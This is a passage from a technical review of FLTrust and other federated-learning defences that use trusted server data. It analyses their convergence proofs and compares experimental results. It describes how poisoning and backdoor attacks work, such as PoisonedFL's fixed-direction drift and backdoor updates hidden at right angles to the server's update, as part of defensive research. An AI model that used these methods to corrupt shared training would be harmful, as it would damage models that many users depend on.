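- All the clients' datasets and the root dataset are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Gradients from individual examples rarely lie extremely far from their average.

The loss of a deep neural network is not convex, and federated clients usually take many steps between messages. The assumption of a common distribution excludes uneven client data. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trial and Trust* that this assumption does not fit the federated setting for which FLTrust was designed.

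The theorem concerns the distance between the model's parameters and the best possible ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, after t rounds,

distance ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ × starting distance + 12γΔ₁/ρ

Here γ is the step size, and ρ is meant to be the fraction by which the distance shrinks each round. The last term is the error that remains however long training continues. It depends on the root dataset through

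Δ₁ = σ₁ × √(2(d ln 6 + ln(3/δ)) / |D₀|)

where d is the number of parameters, |D₀| is the number of root examples, and σ₁ is a noise constant that describes how much the gradient varies from example to example in any one direction. The proof has to limit the error of the root gradient in every direction at once. It does so by checking a grid of up to 6ᵈ directions, which is where d ln 6 comes from. Cao and colleagues took this technique from *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which used it for a defence that has no root data but needs an honest majority.

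The remaining error grows with the square root of d/|D₀|. Cao and colleagues recommend a root dataset of 100 examples. With that many examples and a small neural network of 100,000 parameters, Δ₁ is about 60 times the noise constant. Reducing Δ₁ to the noise constant would take roughly 358,000 root examples, and a company with that much clean, representative data might not need federated learning.

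Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, observe that error bounds of this order are hardly better than the server could achieve by training on its root data alone. Even if FLTrust's theorem were correct, it would therefore show only that the attackers' influence is limited, not that the honest clients contribute anything.

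### A gap in the proof

The theorem is useful only if ρ is positive, so that the distance shrinks from round to round. The proof in the appendix does not allow this. It shows that in each round

new distance ≤ (√(1 − μ²/4λ²) + 24γΔ₂ + 2γλ) × old distance + 12γΔ₁

and defines ρ as 1 minus the expression in brackets. The square root is the shrinkage from ordinary gradient descent with the step size that the proof prescribes, γ = μ/(2λ²). The term with Δ₂ is another allowance for the limited size of the root dataset, and it is always positive. The last term in the brackets, 2γλ, covers what attackers might do.

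With the prescribed step size, 2γλ equals μ/λ. The square root is at least 1 − μ²/4λ², and because μ cannot be larger than λ, adding μ/λ always brings the factor above 1. For example, if μ is a tenth of λ, the square root is about 0.999 and the factor is at least about 1.099. Over 100 rounds, such a bound allows the distance to grow about 12,000-fold. Choosing another step size does not help, because gradient descent can at best be guaranteed to multiply the distance by 1 − γμ, and adding 2γλ gives at least 1 + γλ. Cao and colleagues state their final result for a factor below 1, which never occurs. There appears to be no published correction.

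The fault comes from a lemma that bounds the distance between the combined update and the true gradient. Even with perfect root data, the bound is twice the gradient's length, which is loose enough to allow a step directly opposite the gradient. FLTrust rules out such a step by giving no weight to updates that point away from the server's own. Accounting for this reduces the factor from 2 to √2, but the sum is still above 1.

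FLTrust can fail to converge when all the clients are malicious, so even a better lemma could not prove convergence for every number of malicious clients. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from the origin and the model is at (10, 0). The root data are perfect, so the server's update is (−10, 0). Every client sends (−1, 9.95), which has the same length as the server's update and a cosine of 0.1 with it. Since all the trust scores are equal, the combined update is also (−1, 9.95). The step size prescribed for this loss is one half, so the model moves to (9.5, 4.98), and its distance from the origin grows from 10 to 10.7. If the attackers repeat this, the distance doubles about every ten rounds.

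Even a few honest clients can prevent this. If one honest client sends (−10, 0) and 20 malicious ones send (−1, 9.95), the distance falls to 8.7, because the honest client has ten times the trust score of each attacker. With 100 malicious clients instead of 20, it rises to 10.2. A correct theorem would therefore need some assumption about honest clients, though probably a much weaker one than an honest majority. The gap in the proof does not affect FLTrust's experimental results, but no theorem supports them.

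### Zeno's theorem

Zeno scores each update by how much it reduces the loss on a few root examples, drops the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. Its theorem does not require a convex loss, so it could apply to neural networks. Because a non-convex loss can have many low points, Xie and colleagues bound the length of the gradient instead of the distance to the best model. A gradient near zero means training has settled, though not necessarily on a good model.

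For n clients, of which q are malicious, the bound on the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds has a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and a part that remains:

2(b − q + 1)(n − q)V / (n − b)²

Overestimating the number of attackers weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose 12 of 20 clients are malicious, and let V be the variance of honest gradients. The remaining part of the bound is 0.25V when b = 12. It is about ten times larger if the server cautiously sets b to 15, and it reaches 128V at b = 19.

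The theorem requires a large enough b, an unbiased root loss, and honest gradients with limited size and variance. According to Xie and colleagues, the bound does not depend on how noisy the root loss is, so in theory a single root example would be enough.

Molodtsov and colleagues identified a mistake in the proof of that conclusion. The root loss is an unbiased estimate for any model fixed in advance. But Zeno uses the root examples to choose which updates to keep, so the new model depends on those examples, and its loss on them is no longer unbiased. Suppose the data consist of ten equally common kinds of example, and each of ten attackers sends an update that fits a different kind and harms the other nine. Whichever example the server draws, one malicious update will fit it and score very well. The proof treats the improvement on that one example as an improvement on all the data. A larger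 root sample reduces the problem, because an update then has to do well on many examples.

Zeno's separate bound for uneven data requires the server to hold the whole training set. It includes the term 4bG/n, where G is an upper limit on the average squared length of honest gradients. The squared length of the overall gradient can never exceed G, so the bound gives no information once b reaches a quarter of the n clients. Zeno's guarantee against a malicious majority therefore applies only when the clients' data are alike.

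### Later proofs

Molodtsov and colleagues proved a theorem for their method, BANT, that avoids the mistake in Zeno's proof. The server weights each client by how much its gradient reduces the loss on the root data, and ignores gradients that increase it. It also carries over part of each client's weight from earlier rounds, so an honest client does not lose all its weight when one of its gradients happens to increase the loss. The theorem needs only one honest client per round, and the set of malicious clients may change over time. However, training can be slow. With one honest client among 20, the part of the bound that shrinks over time is 20 times larger than when all are honest. The theorem also requires a convex loss, but a variant that searches for the client weights with the lowest root loss has a similar guarantee without convexity.

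BANT's bound includes two error terms that remain after any number of rounds. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/|D₀|, where |D₀| is the size of the root dataset. The other is three times δ₁, which measures how far honest participants' gradients differ from the overall gradient. The server counts as one of these participants, so δ₁ also covers any difference between the root data's source and the clients' data. Adding more root examples from the same source does not reduce this term.

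Some proofs cover only certain attacks. In *ByGARS*, Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020) used root data to compute a reputation score for each client. They proved convergence with any number of attackers, but only for strongly convex losses and attackers who distort gradients with multiplicative noise.

Zhao and Wan addressed the problem that the error grows with the number of parameters. Their method looks for directions in which the clients' gradients are unusually spread out, which is a sign of tampering. It removes gradients that lie far out in those directions and repeats this until only a few such directions remain. In these it uses the average gradient of the root data, and in all others it uses the average of the remaining clients' gradients. The method therefore relies on the root data in only a little over 8/α directions, or about 80 if a tenth of the clients are honest, instead of 100,000.

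The resulting error does not grow with the number of parameters, d, if the number of clients is at least proportional to d/α, where α is the fraction of clients that are honest. For 100,000 parameters and a tenth of clients honest, that is about a million clients. Zhao and Wan also assume that clients and server draw their data from the same distribution.

The experiments used 500 clients, 350 of them malicious, and 50 root examples. On a linear model with 25 parameters, the new method did about as well as Zeno and a distance-based filter. With 100 or more parameters, only the new method still converged reasonably. The attackers in these linear tests sent only random noise. The new method also did best on a small neural network for handwritten digits, but that network has about 25,000 parameters, far too many for the theorem to apply with 500 clients.

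Zhao and Wan call their method optimal because its error on the basic problem of estimating a mean matches a limit that no method can beat. However, they prove that limit only for very small root datasets. With 100,000 parameters and a tenth of the clients honest, the proof covers at most 12 root examples. The best achievable error with larger root datasets is still an open question.

The root data also have to stay secret. Zhao and Wan describe an attacker who knows the average gradient of the root data and can alter half the honest messages by reflecting them through that average. If the honest gradients average 4 and the root data give 3, the altered ones average 2. The two groups are mirror images around the root average, so the server cannot tell which is honest and does no better than it would with the root data alone. Theorems that assume a secret root dataset therefore do not apply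 when the server uses a public benchmark as its root data or when its root data have leaked.

### From theorems to actual root datasets

A proof can show that a trust anchor can in principle replace an honest majority, and how the amount of root data needed depends on the number of parameters and the honest share, but not that a particular root dataset meets the assumptions. Kritharakis and colleagues, for example, assume that the loss on the server's data is a suitable substitute for the true loss. The server cannot check this directly, because the true loss depends on data that only the clients can see. It is also hard to tell from the root examples what they lack. Even if the server could draw 100 examples at random from the clients' combined data, it would have a 37% chance of missing a class that made up 1% of those data.

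## Experiments with clean and representative root data

In an experiment, researchers can give the server exactly the root dataset that the theory requires. They divide one large dataset among simulated clients and set aside a random sample for the server, so they know that the sample is clean and representative, whereas a real operator's root data will usually be worse. Cao and colleagues used such a sample in their main tests of FLTrust, which gives a client's update more weight the closer its direction is to that of an update computed from the root data.

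### FLTrust's original tests

In 2021, Cao and colleagues presented results on six datasets. Two were versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one version every client had a similar mix of digits, and in the other about half the images of each digit went to a single group of ten clients. The others were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, CH-MNIST (microscope images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients) and sensor readings from the phones of 30 people. In the phone dataset, each person was a client and the model had to recognise activities such as walking and sitting.

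The server had 100 root examples. Most tests had 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. All clients took part in every round, for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds. The attackers knew everything about the training, including the honest clients' data and the server's own update. They tried label flipping, an attack designed against Krum, another against the median and trimmed mean, and an adaptive attack that Cao and colleagues designed against FLTrust. The table gives the share of test examples that the final model got wrong under the worst of these four attacks.

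| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Median, worst attack | Plain averaging, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 4% | 4% | 4% | 13% | 16% |
| MNIST, uneven | 4% | 5% | 6% | 90% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 11% | 14% | 27% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 18% | 20% | 82% | 90% |
| Phone sensors | 3% | 4% | 5% | 13% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST | 10% | 10% | 13% | 47% | 64% |

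Under attack, FLTrust's error was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging with no attack. On uneven MNIST, the attack designed against FLTrust did far more damage to median aggregation, raising its error to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

The result on evenly distributed MNIST is the least informative, because even plain averaging, which has no defence, kept its error at 16% or less. The attacks may therefore have been too weak to test a defence. Weak tests are common in the field. Khan and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of papers on defences used only MNIST and about 40% used only simple attacks. Cao and colleagues did better on both counts, but they ran most of their follow-up experiments on MNIST alone.

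The FLTrust experiments also included a backdoor attack in which malicious clients trained on examples with a trigger and then multiplied their updates by the number of clients. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked on every targeted image in Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of MNIST split unevenly among clients. The median and the trimmed mean stopped the attack on some datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it succeeded 96% of the time under both. Under FLTrust, its success rate was at most 3% on every dataset.

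The paper reports two different figures for how many attackers FLTrust can tolerate. In one experiment on uneven MNIST, its error stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack when up to 90% of clients were malicious, even under the adaptive attack. In a second experiment, which ran the adaptive attack on all six datasets, the limit was just over 40% for uneven MNIST and ranged from about 40% to a little over 60% for the others. The lower figures are safer to rely on, and they are still well above what the older rules managed. Krum's error reached 90% with 10% of clients malicious, and the errors of the median and trimmed mean passed 85% when 40% of clients were malicious.

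### What each part of FLTrust contributes

Cao and colleagues then removed or changed one part of FLTrust at a time, using MNIST data split unevenly among clients. When the server ignored the clients and trained only on its 100 root examples, its error was 21%, compared with 5% for the full method. In this test, honest clients improved on what the server could learn alone, which the proofs had not established, and they still did when a fifth of the clients were malicious.

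The number of root examples mattered much less than the theory suggests. Cao and colleagues tried root datasets of 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough, since larger sets helped only slightly. The error bound in their theorem has to cover errors in every direction, but in practice the server only needs an update good enough to distinguish helpful client updates from harmful ones.

Two parts of the formula turned out to be essential:

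- Setting negative cosines to zero. Without this step the error was 28% with no attack, and at least 90% under every attack.
- Shortening long updates. Without any rescaling, the error stayed at 8% or less under the untargeted attacks but rose to 94% under the backdoor attack, because the enlarged updates wrecked the model.

Lengthening short updates made little difference. A version that only shortened long updates had an error of 6% throughout, at most one percentage point worse than the full method.

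The most surprising result was that including the server's own update in the average raised the error to 94% under the adaptive attack. The error rose only slightly otherwise, to 7% without an attack and to between 8% and 10% under the existing attacks. Cao and colleagues attribute the increases to honest clients' loss of influence, which may account for the small ones but hardly for the jump to 94%. The server's update alone gives an error of 21%, and the average without it gives 6%, so it is hard to see why a mixture of the two should do far worse than either. The result is a reason to leave the server's update out of the average, although its cause is not well understood.

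### A root dataset left over from earlier training

Many companies now train a model centrally and use federated learning only to adapt it to users' data. The company can then keep some of the original training data as a root dataset at almost no cost. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust in this situation for a summer school on federated learning. They first trained an image model to recognise ten kinds of sketch, such as circles, clouds and donuts, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients with uneven data then trained only its final layer (12,810 of roughly 970,000 parameters) for 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 sketches from the first stage, 100 of each kind.

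Malicious clients tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model classify any sketch with a small white mark in the corner as a donut. They added the mark to a fifth of their training sketches and labelled those "donut", but otherwise followed the normal procedure. The table shows the backdoor's success rate after 50 rounds and the malicious clients' combined weight in the average.

| Malicious clients | Success, plain averaging | Success, FLTrust | Weight, plain averaging | Weight, FLTrust |
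|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34% | 18% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50% | 27% |
| All | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

FLTrust greatly reduced the backdoor's success as long as some clients were honest, and it had no measurable effect on accuracy for ordinary sketches. When every client was malicious, it had almost no effect because it could only shift weight from one poisoned update to another.

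FLTrust achieved this without rejecting any clients, as every client had a positive trust score in every round. Honest clients' scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious clients' scores 0.16 to 0.29, so FLTrust roughly halved the malicious clients' weight. Success rates fell by much more than half, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute to FLTrust rescaling malicious updates to be no longer than the server's, whereas plain averaging counts them at full length.

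The backdoor was still growing when training stopped after 50 rounds. With half the clients malicious, its success rate over the last ten rounds rose from 3.0% to 4.0% under FLTrust and from 27.3% to 31.3% under plain averaging. Perifanis and Pavlidis therefore conclude that FLTrust slows the backdoor but does not eliminate it. The growth would not necessarily continue with more training, since backdoor success rates stayed at 3% or below when Cao and colleagues ran FLTrust for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds. However, the two experiments used different models and attacks, and Cao and colleagues' clients took a single training step per round instead of a full pass through their data.

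In a second attack, malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts. The results show that the number of malicious clients can be a misleading guide to the damage. Under plain averaging, three malicious clients holding 64% of all the circles caused the model to misclassify 12.6% of circles as donuts, while five holding only 21% had no effect in another run. FLTrust reduced the 12.6% to 0.8%, close to the rate without an attack. It again did not help when all the clients were malicious, and the model misclassified 98% of circles.

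Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the attackers did not try to evade FLTrust. The root data came from the same source as the test images, which favours the defence. However, the clients' data were harder than the root data, because Perifanis and Pavlidis chose for the clients the sketches that were hardest for the starting model.

### What a direction check cannot measure

Malicious clients can have positive trust scores while planting a backdoor because most of a client's update can be at right angles to the server's update. If the cosine between the two updates is c, the part of the client's update along the server's update has c times the length of the whole, and by Pythagoras's theorem the part at right angles has √(1 − c²) times that length. For a cosine of 0.2, the part at right angles has √(1 − 0.04), or about 98%, of the length of the client's update.

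| Cosine with the server's update | Length along the server's update | Length at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 98% |

A trust score depends only on the size of the first part relative to the whole, so it does not indicate where the second part points. In a layer with 12,810 parameters, the second part can point in any of 12,809 independent directions, some harmless and some harmful.

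The server cannot reject updates just because they have a large component at right angles to its own, since honest updates have one too. The honest clients in the sketch experiment had cosines of about 0.4, so this component was about 92% as long as the full update. Some of it is noise, but some comes from information that the clients' data contain and the root data lack, which is why the clients are worth including. If the server removed the whole component from every update, the model could only move in the direction the server had already found from the root data.

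In that experiment, four fifths of a malicious client's sketches had the right labels, and training on them moved the model in roughly the same direction as the server's update, which made the cosine positive. The remaining fifth taught the model to associate the white mark with donuts. No root example has the mark, so the server's update contains almost no information about that association, and the corresponding change is likely to fall mostly in the part of the client's update that the cosine does not measure. Because the backdoor made the malicious updates less similar to its own, the server gave them less weight, but it still added them to the model.

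The experiment's averages give a rough limit on how far malicious clients could move the model towards a backdoor in each round. With half the clients malicious, honest clients had 73% of the weight and a mean cosine of 0.43 with the server's update, while malicious clients had 27% of the weight and a mean cosine of 0.16. If the server's update has a length of 1, the combined update moves the model by about 0.73 × 0.43 + 0.27 × 0.16 = 0.36 in the server's direction. Malicious clients who all agreed on a single direction at right angles to the server's could move the model by up to 0.27 × 0.99 ≈ 0.27 in that direction, which is about three quarters of the legitimate progress. The real backdoor must have been weaker than this, since much of the part of a malicious update at right angles to the server's is ordinary noise.

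The second parts of honest clients' updates mostly point in different directions and partly cancel, whereas those of clients planting the same backdoor point the same way round after round. Honest clients' training also does little to undo the backdoor, because their data do not contain the mark either. A larger root dataset from the same source would make the server's direction more accurate but would not solve the problem, because it would still provide only one direction.

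### PoisonedFL

Two of FLTrust's designers later reported an attack that defeats it. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes PoisonedFL, an untargeted attack by fake clients. (This is not the Xie who designed Zeno.) The fake clients have no data, know nothing about the honest clients or the server's defence, and see only the shared model that the server sends to everyone.

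PoisonedFL exploits the way defences limit the damage in each round separately. Xie and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, which cancelled much of their effect. Their attack instead pushes the model in the same randomly chosen direction throughout training. A model that moves one unit per round in a fixed direction will be 6,000 units from its starting point after 6,000 rounds. With a new random direction each round, it will typically be only about 77 units away, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds. An aggregation rule can therefore keep each step small and still let the model drift a long way.

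Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each round. FLTrust's error rose from 3% to 89% on MNIST, from 17% to 88% on Fashion-MNIST and from 35% to 89% on CIFAR-10. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, it rose from 21% to 67%. The attack also broke seven other defences. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust failed even with only 5% as many fake clients as honest ones, and with each of six random directions.

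Measurements on Purchase support the explanation. Under FLTrust, PoisonedFL moved the model 391 units from its starting point, compared with 27 to 45 units under seven other attacks, and every parameter ended up on the side the attacker had chosen. The fake clients' updates had about as much weight as honest ones. Around 144 clients took part in each round, so an equal share would be about 0.7%, and the average was 0.8% for fake clients and 0.7% for honest ones. The fake clients' share varied widely between rounds, so they probably had little or no weight in many rounds and much more than an equal share in others.

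The untargeted attack's success is harder to explain than the backdoor's. A backdoor does not affect the model's performance on the root data, but an untargeted attack does. Once the model starts making mistakes on ordinary examples, the server's update should point back towards a better model. Client updates that keep pushing the model away should then have negative cosine similarity to the server's update and lose all their weight. In these runs that correction was evidently too weak or too late, but Xie and colleagues do not trace how it failed.

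### XFED

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about FLTrust. They too presented a new attack, in which hacked devices poison the model without communicating with each other, and compared it with six existing attacks, including PoisonedFL. They measured damage as the fall in the model's accuracy, averaged over the last tenth of training, with 20% of clients malicious.

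Mouri and colleagues' attack got past every defence they tested except FLTrust. On MNIST, it cut accuracy by about 80 percentage points under several methods that filter out unusual updates, but by only 7 points under FLTrust. The largest loss from any attack under FLTrust, on any dataset, was 12 points. The effect of PoisonedFL ranged from a loss of 7 points to a slight gain. Mouri and colleagues call FLTrust the most consistent defence and recommend it wherever an operator can collect a small trusted dataset, though they found that it depends heavily on the mix of classes in that dataset. Their own trusted dataset was ideal, with 100 examples drawn from the training data and equal numbers from each class.

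A loss of 12 points would still be serious in many applications, and it is three times the worst loss in FLTrust's original tests. But it is much smaller than the collapse that Xie and colleagues reported.

### Why the two results differ

The table compares the two sets of tests. The last six rows give the increase in error, in percentage points, that PoisonedFL caused. FLAME and Multi-Krum are defences that don't use root data. FLAME filters out unusual updates, and Multi-Krum averages several updates selected in much the same way as Krum selects one.

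| | Xie and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,440 | 30 to 200, but 10,000 and 50,000 in two tests |
| Rounds on MNIST | 6,000 | 275 |
| Learning rate on MNIST | 0.01 | 1 |
| Clients' data on MNIST | Uneven | Even |
| FLTrust, MNIST | 85 | 7 |
| FLTrust, CIFAR-10 | 54 | 6 |
| FLTrust, Purchase | 46 | 3 |
| FLAME, MNIST | 86 | 4 |
| Multi-Krum, MNIST | 73 | 5 |
| Plain averaging, MNIST | 88 | 84 |

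The two sets of tests also disagree about defences other than FLTrust. In Mouri and colleagues' tests, PoisonedFL failed against FLAME and Multi-Krum, both of which it had broken in the original tests. In both sets of tests it did serious damage under plain averaging and, on some datasets, under the median and the trimmed mean. PoisonedFL was therefore probably weaker in Mouri and colleagues' tests, and its failure against FLTrust there is not strong evidence that root data in particular helps. Mouri and colleagues write that the attack is very sensitive to its parameters and does not carry over well to small groups of clients.

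The number of clients cannot be the whole explanation. When Mouri and colleagues repeated the Purchase test with 10,000 clients instead of 100, the damage PoisonedFL did rose from 5 to 41 points under Multi-Krum but stayed between 3 and 4 points under FLTrust. With 50,000 clients and a different dataset, the damage under FLTrust was 2 points. Uneven data are also an unlikely cause, because Xie and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 at every level of unevenness they tested.

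Training length is a more plausible cause, since the effect of PoisonedFL builds up over rounds and the original MNIST tests ran for about 22 times as many. However, the shorter tests used a learning rate 100 times higher, so each round could move the model further, and comparing only the number of rounds overstates the difference.

The two teams may also have tested different versions of FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues say its trust scores depend partly on a client's "historical behavior", which the original method does not use. If their program works that way, they tested a combination of root data and reputation, which might be particularly effective against clients that behave the same way in every round.

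Finally, the root data may have matched the clients' data less well in the original PoisonedFL tests than in Mouri and colleagues' tests, at least on Purchase. Even without an attack, FLTrust's error on Purchase in the original tests was 21%, compared with 9% for plain averaging, which suggests that the server's update was a poor guide. Mouri and colleagues found a gap of less than one point on the same dataset. FLTrust was also more vulnerable to older attacks in the original tests. Min-Max, for example, raised its error on Purchase by 44 points, compared with 9 in Mouri and colleagues' tests. Part of that difference arose because Xie and colleagues let Min-Max see every honest client's update and Mouri and colleagues did not. But poor root data cannot explain the original results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where FLTrust was within about one point of plain averaging before the attack and still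 collapsed.

None of these differences explains the conflict by itself. The later tests most likely favoured the defence because they combined a less well-tuned attack, shorter training and perhaps a modified FLTrust. Running each team's program in the other's setting would settle the question.

Until someone does, the successful attack should count for more than the successful defence, because one attack that works under realistic conditions is enough to refute a claim of security, while a defence that survives eight attacks may still fail against a ninth. Cao and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that stronger attacks on FLTrust might exist. Relying on FLTrust alone would therefore be unwise in an open system where anyone can enrol fake phones and training runs for thousands of rounds. The case for it is better among a small number of known organisations, such as banks and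 hospitals, where Xie and colleagues accept that their attack is harder to carry out because members are usually checked before they can join.

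## Experiments with unrepresentative root data

An operator rarely has a random sample of its clients' data to use as a root dataset. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, whose employees typed on Gboard to produce reference data for next-word prediction. Those employees probably don't write like Google's users as a whole. Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust with deliberately skewed root data to measure the damage from such a mismatch.

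### Too many examples of one class

The tests vary the bias probability, which is the fraction of the server's 100 root examples drawn from a single class. The server picks the rest at random from the other classes. With ten classes, a bias of 0.1 gives an even mix. At 0.4, the favoured class supplies 40 examples and each of the others about seven. At 0.8, the others supply about two each, and at 1.0 none. All the labels are correct, and a fifth of the clients are malicious.

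The table shows the final model's error under the attack designed against FLTrust. The root data has an even mix of classes when the bias is 0.17 for the phone-sensor dataset, which has six classes, and 0.125 for CH-MNIST, which has eight.

| Dataset | Even mix | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even client data | 4% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 90% | 90% |
| MNIST, uneven client data | 6% | 7% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
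| Fashion-MNIST | 14% | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| Phone sensors | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 48% | 48% |
| CH-MNIST | 13% | 14% | 14% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

On CIFAR-10, the error rises from 20% with an even mix to 27% at a bias of 0.4, 68% at 0.6 and 90% at 0.8, which is no better than guessing. At 0.8, the error is just as high without an attacker. Up to a bias of 0.4, the error rises by no more than seven percentage points under any attack on any dataset.

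Beyond 0.4, the breaking point depends on the dataset. At a bias of 0.6, the CH-MNIST model was reduced to guessing while the phone-sensor model had an error of only 9%. It also depends on the attack, as the errors at a bias of 0.6 show:

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping | Attack on Krum | Attack on trimmed mean | Attack on FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even client data | 5% | 5% | 89% | 12% | 12% |
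| MNIST, uneven client data | 8% | 10% | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15% | 12% | 90% | 21% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21% | 24% | 33% | 63% | 68% |
| Phone sensors | 6% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| CH-MNIST | 13% | 17% | 17% | 20% | 89% |

On evenly distributed MNIST, the attack designed against Krum raised the model's error to 89%, while the one designed against FLTrust raised it to only 12%. On CIFAR-10, the attack on FLTrust raised the error by 47 percentage points, about four times as much as the attack on Krum. Dividing the MNIST digits unevenly among the clients cut the error under the Krum attack from 89% to 12%. The level of skew tolerated on one task therefore does not carry over to another, and operators cannot use these tables to choose a safe level.

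Skewed root data did not help the backdoor attack much. The attack's success rate was at most 6% on every dataset up to a bias of 0.8. The low rate for CIFAR-10 at 0.8 is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that has failed completely does not respond to the trigger either.

The root datasets in these tests are also small as well as skewed. At a bias of 0.8, only 20 examples must cover the other nine classes, and a random draw misses at least one of those classes about 64% of the time, compared with 8% at a bias of 0.6. Missing classes may therefore account for part of the collapse between those two levels. A root dataset of 1,000 examples with a bias of 0.8 would have about 22 examples of each of the other classes, which might be enough. However, Cao and colleagues varied the size only for unskewed root data.

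### Honest clients lose weight and attackers gain it

Skew does two kinds of harm. Suppose that a model has two parameters, the first important for common data and the second for a rare kind. A representative root dataset gives the server's update as (0.8, 0.6), and one that lacks the rare kind gives (1, 0). Three clients send updates of length 1:

| Client | Update | Trust score, representative root data | Trust score, skewed root data |
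|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, common data | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Honest, rare data | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Malicious | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.6 |

With representative root data, the malicious client has no influence and the combined update is about (0.57, 0.43). With skewed root data, the honest client with rare data has no influence. The combined update is then (1, 0) without the attacker, so the model learns nothing about the rare data. With the attacker, it is (0.85, −0.3), and the model gets worse on the rare data in every round. The malicious update receives weight because it moves the first parameter in the right direction, and the skewed root data contain no information about the second parameter.

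At a bias of 0.6, the errors without an attack reflect the first harm, and the further increase under attack reflects the second. Attackers caused most of the damage. On CIFAR-10, skew alone raised the error from 18% to 21%, and the attack on FLTrust then raised it to 68%. An operator who tested this root dataset with honest clients would see the error rise by three percentage points and might well accept that.

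In 2026, Mouri and colleagues repeated the test on Purchase, the dataset of shopping records, using their own attack and 20% malicious clients, and found a more gradual decline. The last column is the accuracy without an attack minus the attack's impact.

| Bias probability | Accuracy, no attack | Attack impact (percentage points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91% | 8.83 | 65.08% |
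| 0.3 | 71.52% | 9.95 | 61.57% |
| 0.5 | 68.50% | 10.25 | 58.25% |
| 0.7 | 61.90% | 14.82 | 47.08% |
| 0.9 | 60.22% | 17.11 | 43.11% |

Here skew did more harm by itself than by strengthening the attack. As the bias rose from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy without an attack fell by 13.7 points and the attack's impact grew by 8.3 points.

Purchase has 100 classes, so a bias of 0.01 would give each class an equal share of the root data. If the server again had 100 examples and bias is defined as in the original tests, at least nine classes were missing at a bias of 0.1. At 0.9, only ten examples were left for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 were missing, yet the model still reached 60% accuracy. This is probably because the clients' data were evenly distributed. When all honest clients have the same mix of data, skewed root data lower their trust scores by similar amounts. FLTrust divides each score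 by the sum of all the scores, so without an attacker the clients' shares hardly change. Skewed root data can reduce one honest client's influence relative to another's only if their data differ.

This does not explain why accuracy fell without an attack. One possible cause is the rescaling step. A model quickly learns to recognise 90 examples of a single class, after which the server's update becomes very short. FLTrust shortens every client's update to match, which would slow training. Neither team reports the lengths of the updates, so this is a conjecture.

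In the most extreme case, no client has a positive trust score, so FLTrust's formula divides zero by zero. The version that Perifanis and Pavlidis used then applies the server's own update, so the model trains on the same skewed data that caused the problem.

### Groups missing from a random sample

A random sample can also leave out whole groups. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of n examples misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 1% of the population and a sample of 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, the 37% mentioned earlier.

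| Group's share of the population | Missing from 100 examples | Missing from 300 | Missing from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

When there are several small groups, a sample will almost certainly miss at least one. If ten groups each make up 1% of the data, a sample of 100 includes all of them less than 1% of the time. Even when a group is included, a single example is a weak basis for judging a client's update. A sample needs roughly 900 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least five from a 1% group.

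Overall error rates can hide a model's failure on a small group. If a model is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data, its overall error rises by at most one percentage point, the smallest difference that Cao and colleagues' tables can show. To detect the failure, an operator would have to measure the error for each group separately, which requires test examples from the group missing from the root dataset.

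A server can do better than random sampling if it knows the groups. Perifanis and Pavlidis, for example, kept 100 sketches of each class. But this does not balance groups within a class, such as people who draw clouds in an unusual style.

### Differences within a class and over time

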